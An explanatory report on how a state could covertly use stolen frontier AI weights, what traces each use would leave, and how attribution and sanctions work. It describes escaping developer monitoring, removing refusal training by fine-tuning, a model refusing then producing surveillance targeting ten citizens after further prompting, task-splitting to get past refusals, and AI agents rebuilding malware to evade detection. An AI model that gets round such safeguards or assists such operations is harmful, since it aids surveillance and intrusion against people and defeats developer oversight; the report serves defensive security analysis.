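# How a State Could Use Stolen Frontier AI Weights in Secret, and What Traces Each Use Would Leave

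## What a thief of model weights gets, and what would give the theft away

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training and then uses to turn inputs into outputs. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they fill a file of a terabyte or more. Anyone with a copy of that file and powerful enough computers can run the model. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) are therefore a natural target for espionage, and a state that obtained them could use them in secret. How long it could do so before outsiders found out would depend on what it did with them, because each use leaves different traces.

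### What weights are and what they cost

Training begins with an architecture, a design that fixes how many weights the model has and how they connect. The weights start out more or less random. The developer feeds the model text in batches, and after each batch a procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. After trillions of words, the weights together encode grammar, facts and programming, although no single weight stands for any of these.

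Inference means running a finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, which changes how the model behaves. Developers use it, for example, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which doesn't require access to the teacher's weights.

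A thief of model weights avoids the cost of training and pays only for running the model (inference), which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words. These figures are for models that have long since been surpassed, and they leave out salaries and much of the infrastructure.

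Stealing weights also leaves the developer's own copy in place. The service keeps running and customers notice no difference, so nothing is visibly missing. The developer cannot undo the theft by getting a copy back, because the thief may have kept another. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The public learned of both because copies appeared on the internet, where a state that wanted to keep its copy secret would be unlikely to put it.

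### What possession gives and what it lacks

RAND named only two things that someone holding stolen weights would still need: computing power for inference and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to guard than the weights because it is a short description that many of the developer's engineers have to know, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directed the RAND centre behind the study, added some machine-learning expertise to the list and called all of it "fairly small potatoes" beside the cost of producing the weights. The thief also needs software to spread a very large model over many chips and keep it answering at a useful speed, but a state with its own AI industry already employs people who write such software for domestic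 models. Chips may limit such a state more than software does, because although a short conversation costs only half a cent, an agency that wants thousands of copies working around the clock needs a data centre.

Stealing the weights does not give a thief the ability to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer's techniques and design know-how as a separate asset, scattered over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The weights reveal some of that know-how, but a thief would have to steal the rest separately or rediscover it. The stolen model also falls behind newer ones. The paper reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a rival could match the stolen model two years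 later with an eighth of the original computing. How much this hurts the thief depends on the purpose. Nevo thought it relevant to economic competition between countries, although even there a theft might give the thief years of advantage. The existence of a better model elsewhere makes no difference to someone who wants the stolen one for a single terrible thing it can already do.

Despite these gaps, a state that runs the weights in its own building escapes the developer's monitoring, because it sends the developer no requests. A developer that sells access to a model can watch how customers use it and close their accounts. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described hacking operations that had used its models between December 2025 and August 2026 in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). It disrupted the activity in each case and, where appropriate, told the authorities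 what it had learned. It could do so because the requests went through its own service. Some attacks show up only when an investigator links many requests over time, according to a security blog's digest of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models for that reason.

Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers by invitation, have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with a broader set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Anthropic also shows customers a summary of a model's written reasoning (the intermediate steps before the final answer), whereas a holder of the weights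 can read every step. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights, but Nevo regarded it as no real obstacle because further fine-tuning can remove it.

A developer whose weights are stolen also loses the ability to cut off the thief's use of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in an April 2026 incident, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its models and were using them outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The contractors' route to the models had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. It could do so because the contractors had access to the models but no copy of the weights.

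With the file, the chips and the staff in place, a state has four main uses to choose from, and it can combine them:

- It can run the model inside an intelligence service, for tasks such as sifting intercepted messages or searching software for flaws.
- It can launder the weights, training them further until the result can pass as a model of its own making.
- It can make the stolen model a teacher and distil its abilities into a domestic one.
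- It can withhold from the public whatever it builds with the model, so that the gains go to the state and its chosen laboratories while no product appears.

### The theft, the use and four degrees of exposure

Stealing the weights and using them leave separate traces. A break-in may show in login records, unusual traffic out of a data centre or an employee's conduct, which the developer's own security staff are best placed to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates a defender's chance of catching a thief during the copying, and separately examines forensic watermarks, patterns that a developer puts into the weights so that it can identify a copy afterwards. Once the copying has ended unnoticed, the defender must rely mostly on traces of what the thief does next, which are the concern here.

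A trace is anything an outsider could observe that is more likely if the stolen model is in use than if it is not. The greater the ratio between those two likelihoods, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 5 per cent chance that a certain state has stolen a certain model, and then observes that state's hackers doing something three times as likely with the model as without it. The odds of theft rise from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability from 5 to about 14 per cent. An observer can therefore find a genuine trace and still have good reason to think that no theft took place.

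Exposure can go to four degrees:

1. A suspicion: someone has grounds to think that a state has stolen the weights, without having seen anything the stolen model did.
2. A capability noticed: someone sees the state do what its known models could not have done, or could have done only with difficulty.
3. A model recognised: someone shows that a particular system descends from a particular developer's weights.
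4. A theft proved: someone can show that the state took the weights, or had them taken, without the developer's consent.

Each can occur without the next. A developer might find an unexplained transfer in its records and suspect a foreign service, but learn nothing more. A year later, that country's hackers might begin to find zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, faster than its published models would allow. Outsiders would then have noticed a capability, but the country may have secretly built a better model of its own. A researcher might then obtain a copy of the hackers' model and find that its weights match the developer's. Even so, the service might have bought the file from a criminal gang that stole it for money. These events can also happen in a different order. A defector with the right documents could prove the theft in its first week, before the model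 had done anything noticeable.

A stolen model is hard to recognize by its answers because one model can resemble another without any theft of weights. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused China-based companies of distilling American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The accusation covered six firms, with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so the new model can pick up the original's phrasing and mistakes. If a Chinese model answers like Claude, distillation through ordinary customer accounts explains the likeness at least as well as stolen weights do.

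### Who could notice, and what they could examine

The developer is best placed to recognize a stolen model, because it has the original for comparison and may have planted a watermark or a trigger, which is a secret input that the model has been trained to answer in a distinctive way. Sometimes only the developer could make the comparison. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to offer outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If a state stole a model like that, independent researchers would have no public outputs from the original to compare with the copy's.

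A rival intelligence service could learn of a theft through informants or intercepted messages, without seeing the model. It may keep the discovery secret, because publishing it could expose an informant. Developers and such services are becoming less separate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI companies recruiting from the intelligence agencies as foreign spies target them. Independent researchers, in universities and security firms, can test whatever the suspect state makes available. The public mostly learns what one of these groups chooses to disclose, so an agency could have proved a theft in a classified file without the public knowing.

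What any of them can establish depends on their access to the suspect model.

| Access | What the observer can examine | How far it can lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Effects in the world, such as hacking operations or purchases of chips, and the word of informants | To a suspicion or a noticed capability; further only with help from documents or people |
| Outputs only | Answers to questions of the observer's choosing | Sometimes to recognition, with distillation as a rival explanation |
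| Weights | The numbers themselves, side by side with the original if the observer has it | To recognition on much firmer ground, though the numbers cannot show who took them |

How much access outsiders have to a stolen model depends largely on how the thief uses it. If the model never leaves an intelligence service, outsiders have no access unless there is a leak or a spy. If it runs a commercial chatbot, anyone with an account can see its outputs, and if the thief releases it as an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights as well.

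### Whether it has already happened

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and the latest reporting treats such a theft as a risk. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) relays a Financial Times story of 4 December that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups, but keeping out state-backed attackers takes level 4 or 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had itself placed state attackers with chains of novel zero-days outside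 the scope of its protections, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet meet the standard needed to stop them.

The lack of a confirmed case is thus weak evidence that no theft has occurred. An attacker who can get past a company's defences may well be able to get past its alarms, and a company or government that discovered a theft might keep quiet. Even a law requiring disclosure could leave thefts unknown to the public. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that developers report any theft of weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened, and that the law exempt those reports from public-records rules.

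## Why a state would keep the theft secret

A developer that discovers a theft may say nothing about it, and the thief usually has reasons of its own for silence. The argument that a state could profit from stolen weights for years, with nobody outside finding out, has five premises:

1. The state gains more by hiding the theft than by letting it be known.
2. The weights yield something valuable even if no output reaches anyone who could recognise the model.
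3. The computing this takes does not stand out.
4. The state can alter whatever does reach outsiders so that nobody can show where it came from.
5. Holding back release costs the state less than it protects.

If all five premises hold, the state can benefit from the theft for a long time without being exposed. The argument can hold for one use of the model and fail for another. For example, a state that could not disguise the model well enough to sell it might still run it safely inside an intelligence service. Premise 1 matters for every use, because a state that gained from being known as the thief would have no reason to hide the theft.

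### What the victim would do if it knew

A developer that learned of a theft would try to prevent another. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of motives, Dave Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", because AI companies would tighten their security after a theft. But he also thinks thieves may well get many chances, because security is hard.

The companies' record supports the doubt, because they have not closed the known gaps in their defences against states. According to Mehta, the former White House official Brianna Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on suppliers and restricting what employees can see, and such measures could slow the development of models. That gives a company in a race a reason to put them off while the danger is hypothetical. A confirmed theft would show that the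 danger was real and start an investigation that might find any access the thief still had.

If stronger defences made another theft harder, the loss would be greater for a state whose own developers are further behind. A state only a few months behind would gain little from a second copy, especially if the next theft took a year to prepare. A state that cannot train a frontier model at all would need new thefts to keep up.

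A victim that knew of the theft could also adapt to what the thief does with the model. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes military capabilities that work only while the other side is unaware of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would find countermeasures, such as quieter boats. A spy ring then told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the tracking ability they had lost.

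Stolen weights are unusually exposed to this kind of response because the victim still has the same model. Once the victim knows which model the thief is using, it can use its own copy to search the same software for the same flaws and fix the ones it finds.

Events in December 2026 showed how quickly defenders can begin to respond. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned of a "significant threat" and that eight technology companies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If a foreign service had made the same discovery with a copied model, its advantage would have lasted longest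 if nobody else knew about the discovery. Exposure would not have removed the whole advantage, because new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied, and Faisal notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

### Sanctions, and how often they arrive

Banerjee thinks a state would be less likely than an ideologically motivated hacker to publish a stolen model, because public knowledge of the theft would harm it diplomatically. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests what that harm could include, proposing that the United States act in stages against Chinese laboratories that distil American models. The government would first add the laboratories to the Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to a named company without a licence. A new executive order could then deny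 them American cloud computing for training AI and freeze the assets of individual executives and engineers. If the laboratories did not change their conduct, the government would impose full blocking sanctions and put pressure on foreign cloud companies that kept serving them.

The government could use the same powers after a theft of weights without first proving the theft. To add a company to the Entity List, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A thief therefore cannot rely on the difficulty of proving where a model came from, because well-grounded suspicion may be enough to bring penalties on the companies that helped it.

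Penalties on computing would hurt most, because the thief needs chips to run what it stole. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing in overseas data centres by requiring licences. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

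Yet the US response to distillation suggests that a state could expect only light punishment for theft. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI judged that the six accused companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies kept operating, and one of them, Z.AI, released a new model, GLM-5.4, in late November, although it had been on the Entity List since January 2025 for contributing to Chinese military modernisation. In 2025 a US committee approved listing DeepSeek, which is also one of the six, along with more than 100 other companies. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the administration had not listed them as of June 2026 because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing.

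The US government has been more willing to act over chips. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government blacklisted Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, also one of the six, along with a company called Megaspeed. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will fight the listing. Just Security, which wants much stronger action, estimated that distillation's expected cost to the companies was close to zero. It also says the United States has a reason to be cautious, because China can restrict exports of critical minerals and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself.

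Exposure has nonetheless hurt the companies. The Business Times reports that Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on a much larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers have improved their safeguards against distillation. That delay supports premise 1 better than the record of sanctions does, because the victims discovered the distillation and made it harder without waiting for a government to punish anyone.

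In July 2026 American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

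A state caught with stolen weights could not give that answer. Distillation is not in itself illegal. The advisory accuses the companies of getting the models' outputs in violation of the developers' terms of use, and Just Security considers it an open legal question whether the outputs are trade secrets. But a developer sells outputs and not weights, and a foreign service that breaks into its network to copy the weights cannot describe the break-in as ordinary AI research. Copying the weights would be theft under the Chinese officials' own distinction.

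A more serious charge does not guarantee a heavier penalty, though. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) observed in *Timing of cyber conflict* that the Chinese army had spied on American defence and industrial computers for years, even though its victims frequently discovered the spying. It could continue because many of them had not kept their defences up to date. The response to a theft of frontier weights would probably be stronger, because Washington would take it more seriously than the loss of most industrial secrets. A state planning such a theft cannot know beforehand how severe the response will be. If it gains nothing from publicity, even a modest chance of losing access to chips is reason enough to keep quiet.

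### What publicity could buy

Some states would gain from publicity, because a rival cannot fear a capability it does not know about. Green and Long take their example from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine that will destroy all life after an American attack fails to prevent one because the Americans have not been told about it. Announcing a secret capability may not help, since the rival can dismiss the claim as a bluff. Demonstrating it is more convincing but may show the rival what to repair.

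They advise asking how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. East German intelligence sources alleged that in the early 1980s the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The United States apparently kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations. This ability was hardly unique, and changing how pilots and controllers communicated would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

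In peacetime, a state can have more reason to reveal a capability. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) reviews a later article by Green and Long and agrees that a show of strength can win allies and unsettle rivals, and that this may be worth some loss of military advantage. He adds that a weapon kept too secret to practise with may work less well than expected when it is needed. An intelligence service could practise with a stolen model on networks built for the purpose, but those would lack the defenders and surprises of a real target.

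These are all reasons to reveal what the model can do, but a state may be able to do that without revealing where the model came from. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect while feeding them false information about how the technology worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. A state that stole a model could likewise display its new abilities and credit its own scientists.

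Admitting the theft would strengthen a state's threat only in an unusual case. The victim knows what its own model can do, so it would believe the threat once the state proved it had a copy. But that proof would also confess to the theft and tell the victim which model to study for countermeasures. A state that wants to frighten its rivals can do so in ways that reveal less.

### What secrecy costs in use: Ultra

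Keeping a source secret can mean leaving some of its value unused. Ultra was the codename for intelligence from decrypting the more important enemy ciphers in the Second World War, and its records began to be available only in the 1970s (Hinsley, 1992). Britain protected Ultra with strict rules on how commanders could act on it. A June 1943 agreement between the U.S. War Department and the Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's codebreaking organisation, records these rules (U.S. War Department, 1943).

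Under those rules, a commander could attack a specific land or sea target revealed by Ultra only after appropriate air or land reconnaissance. An enemy who had seen the reconnaissance aircraft would have an ordinary explanation for the attack. Orders to lower units could never contain the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation learned from Ultra. Officers briefing pilots could give them only details that might have come from another source. Under the same rules, a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source, because losing Ultra would damage operations on every front.

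A later American account, the United States Communications Intelligence Board's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (intelligence from intercepted communications), describes other forms of cover. Officers could attribute the contents of a decrypt to a prisoner's interrogation, a reported sighting or a secret agent, real or invented. French units under American command received no decrypts as such and did not know about the source, but according to the account this did not particularly handicap them, because American officers with access were in effect guiding their operations.

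If bad weather grounded the reconnaissance aircraft, the British had no cover story for an attack, and to protect the secret they might let a convoy pass even though they knew its route. Before German bombers struck Coventry on 14 November 1940, Ultra decrypts pointed to a large raid but did not identify Coventry to Winston Churchill as the target, and he expected the bombers over London. The popular story that he knew and left the city undefended to protect Ultra is a legend.

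A state with a stolen model would face a similar choice. If its hackers suddenly outdid their reputation, outsiders might suspect a theft, so the state might leave some of the model's abilities unused. A state whose hackers were already considered highly skilled could use more of those abilities without raising suspicion than one whose hackers were known for clumsy work.

Axelrod and Iliev offer a way to calculate when such restraint pays. Their model concerns a resource for breaking into a target's computers, such as a zero-day, that its owner may lose by using it. *Stealth*, written S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now. *Persistence*, written P, is the same probability if the owner does not. Each period brings an occasion with stakes s, and the owner acts only when s reaches a chosen threshold T. G(T) is the average gain when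 the owner does act, and w is a discount factor that makes later gains count for less. The value V of the resource is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The left-hand part covers periods in which the owner acts, taking the gain and keeping the resource with probability S. The right-hand part covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / (1 − wP + w(P − S) × Pr(s ≥ T))

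Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes in each period, with P at 0.8 and w at 0.9. If use is conspicuous and S is 0.1, the owner does best to wait for a 3 or higher, and the resource is worth 4.29. If S is 0.8, using the resource is no riskier than leaving it alone, so the owner should act on every roll, and the value rises to 12.50. In this example, concealment makes the resource last longer and lets the owner use it on minor occasions. When rare events matter far more than ordinary ones, as they do in international affairs, the best threshold is higher, and an owner whose use would be conspicuous might save the resource for a war.

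Axelrod and Iliev's model fits a single zero-day better than it fits the stolen weights. A victim may find and repair one flaw without learning that an AI discovered it, and the state can then use the AI to find another. The state could therefore use individual flaws fairly freely and be most careful about anything that would reveal it has the weights. Even a flaw in active use can last for months. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for a zero-day attack.

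### A known bomb and a hidden source

The Soviet atomic project shows how a state can hide a source even after its rivals notice the result. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and other agents gave Moscow detailed information on the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, read the reports, but most of the scientists under him did not know they existed. Kurchatov could steer colleagues towards an approach he knew had worked, without explaining why. The Soviet leadership also feared that the material might be a deception, so scientists repeated calculations and experiments the Americans had already done. As with Ultra, the state gave up some of the source's value to protect and verify it.

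The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the design of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Within days an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The debris showed that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic bomb, but not that the design was a copy, because a capable programme working alone might also have built a plutonium bomb. Moscow was slow to publicise the test. Its news agency spoke of large-scale blasting for construction and added that the Soviet Union had long possessed the secret of atomic weapons.

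The spying came to light separately, when American codebreakers read wartime Soviet telegrams that led investigators to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, and the Soviet government denied any connection with him. By then the Soviet Union already had the bomb, which worked just as well after the Americans learned where its design had come from.

The value of keeping the theft of an AI model secret similarly depends on how the state uses the model. If the model has already helped the state's scientists design a better chip, exposure may bring sanctions, but the state keeps the design. Exposure can end much of the benefit if the state is using the model to find flaws in the victim's software or sift the victim's intercepted messages, because the victim can repair the software and change its encryption. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for espionage.

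## Secret use inside an intelligence service

Premise 2 is that stolen weights yield something valuable even if no output reaches anyone who could recognise the model. An intelligence service is a natural place to look for such a use, because much of what it writes, such as translated intercepts, is for colleagues or a handful of officials. But a service also sends phishing emails and malware (software written to break into or damage a computer) to strangers, who may keep them and show them to an investigator.

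### Work that stays inside

Security agencies already use commercial AI models for desk work. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a China-based operation that compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. One operator ran four streams of work at once, giving Claude material in several languages and getting back reports that followed fixed templates. Each template included a section for leverage officials could use against the person. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month.

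Other agencies did similar work. A local Chinese state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual on its method for colleagues. An Iranian security organisation had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and Claude named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

Officials found these reports useful, and the people described in them never received them, so Premise 2 holds for this kind of work. Apart from the chips it needs, a stolen model used this way would be visible mainly through what officials did with the results. An activist whom the police stop on the way to a protest may suspect surveillance but cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote the file. Someone inside the service is more likely to expose the model. A manual that a whole bureau reads can leak, and each additional office with access to the model adds people who could reveal it.

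How much a stolen model would add is less clear. A state can already translate and summarise with open-weight models on its own computers. But Chinese and Iranian agencies went to some trouble to use Claude, which suggests they found it better or more convenient. They also had to send their material to an American company, and much of what the Chinese desks sent came from news sites and social media. With its own copy of a frontier model, a service could also process intercepted calls and stolen personnel files that it would not want a foreign company to see.

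A service could also use a stolen model to find software flaws and store them, and outsiders would have nothing to examine until it used one. Anthropic found Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who had Claude examine the software of network equipment around the clock, write attack code and test it on copies in their own laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

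### Work that reaches a target

Another China-based operation in the report tried to recruit informants among people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude wrote the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The people approached had the messages on their phones and could have shown them to others.

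Intrusions leave more traces. A Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considered the group's targets and methods consistent with Russian state espionage. The group left malware on computers and phones, registered phishing domains and altered the settings of hotel wireless networks. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel operation in July 2026.

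| Work | Who gets the product | What an outsider could examine later |
|---|---|---|
| Translating intercepts, analysing stolen records, planning | Officials | Nothing, unless a document or a person leaves the service |
| Searching software for flaws | The service's own hackers | Nothing until they use a flaw, then the attack code if a defender captures it |
| Breaking into networks | The target's computers | Malware, server addresses and records of the intruder's actions |
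| Influence operations | The public | Posts, articles, accounts and their timing |
| Recruiting informants | The person approached | Messages, if that person keeps and shares them |

The artefacts in the lower rows can show that an operation took place, and sometimes who ran it. It is less clear whether they can show which model the operators used. At present, investigators often don't need the artefacts for this, because the developer can check its own records.

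### What the developer would no longer see

A social media company usually sees an influence operation once the posts are circulating. An AI developer may see one while its operators are still planning it but, as Anthropic notes, loses sight of it once it goes live. If the operators ran their own copy of the model, the developer would not see the planning either. Three of Anthropic's cases give an idea of what evidence would remain.

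Anthropic's internal investigations found three accounts planning propaganda for Iranian state bodies. The company blocks access from Iran, so the users had registered through virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation with Claude, and some of the documents they produced carried official footers. If they had used a stolen copy of the model, those conversations would have stayed on Iranian computers. Outsiders would still have seen material on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, but not the manuals, target databases and plans behind it.

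In the second case, Anthropic's internal detections found four accounts producing content for Russian state media. The company compared Claude's outputs with what the outlets had published and found an exact match in a post on Sputnik Africa's X account. If the outlets had used their own copy of the model, the post would still be public, but outsiders would not have the original output to compare it with, and a pro-Russian post from a Russian state outlet is not suspicious in itself.

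The third case began when All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a network behind a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project had reported that Wagner created and funded the station, which it could have discovered whatever software the network used. The account records added much of the detail, including employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president, regular surveillance of opposition politicians and forged government documents.

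A case from Mali comes closer to secret use of stolen weights. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform itself runs on AI models installed on the service's own premises and can write a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the platform could keep running. Anthropic knew about the platform only because the consultant had used Claude to build it.

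A developer might also notice that a group it had been tracking had stopped opening accounts. That would be weak evidence of theft, because the group could have moved to another company's service or to an open-weight model.

### What Claude should do if its weights are stolen

In principle, a stolen model could refuse to work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it receives strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. Even then, it should not deceive or sabotage the people running it, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

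A stolen model on a government server would get most of its evidence from the thieves, who have no reason to mention the theft. An official-sounding request would not prove a theft. The Chinese bureau with the manual told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, but it was using an ordinary account.

Refusals have been unreliable even on Anthropic's own service. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less reliably when the user split the work into smaller pieces.

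Retraining is the larger problem. Nevo points out in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that further fine-tuning can remove trained-in guardrails, and this instruction could be removed the same way. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining. One reason for that restraint is that a model that resisted whenever it believed it had been stolen could one day resist its rightful developer by mistake. But the restraint also leaves a thief free to try to train away a refusal. Even if the refusal lasted, only the thief would see it, so it would leave no trace outside the building.

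### What the model could add to an attack

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a measure of what such a model can do for hackers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

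Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives AISI's figures in more detail. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The quickest success took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

The range simulated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for models to find. This time it planted none, and experts had reviewed the network's security, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

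AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results are a fair guide to what a thief could do with them, though not to what a member of the public can do. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users and still monitors how they use it. Someone with the weights would not need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could not monitor their use.

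Other conditions made the test easier than a real operation. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding. The results therefore show that a stolen model of this class could be very valuable to a state's hackers, but not whether it could work without the target noticing.

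The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that, in theory, a capable attacker can now get past such detections faster than defenders can write new ones. A defender who catches one version may therefore find it harder to recognise the next.

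### Whose model wrote this?

Researchers can often tell which of several known models wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the outputs of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1 per cent of new texts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Much of the signal came from word choice, and it persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

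Models leave similar patterns in the code they write. Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, collected 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Their classifier was 95.4 per cent accurate at identifying which of five leading models had written a program.

Both scores come from tests in which every sample was written by a model on a known list. An investigator with captured malware has no such list. A person may have written part of the code, several models may have contributed, or the author may be a domestic model that no outsider has seen. Malware is also usually compiled into machine instructions, which removes the comments and many of the names in the original code.

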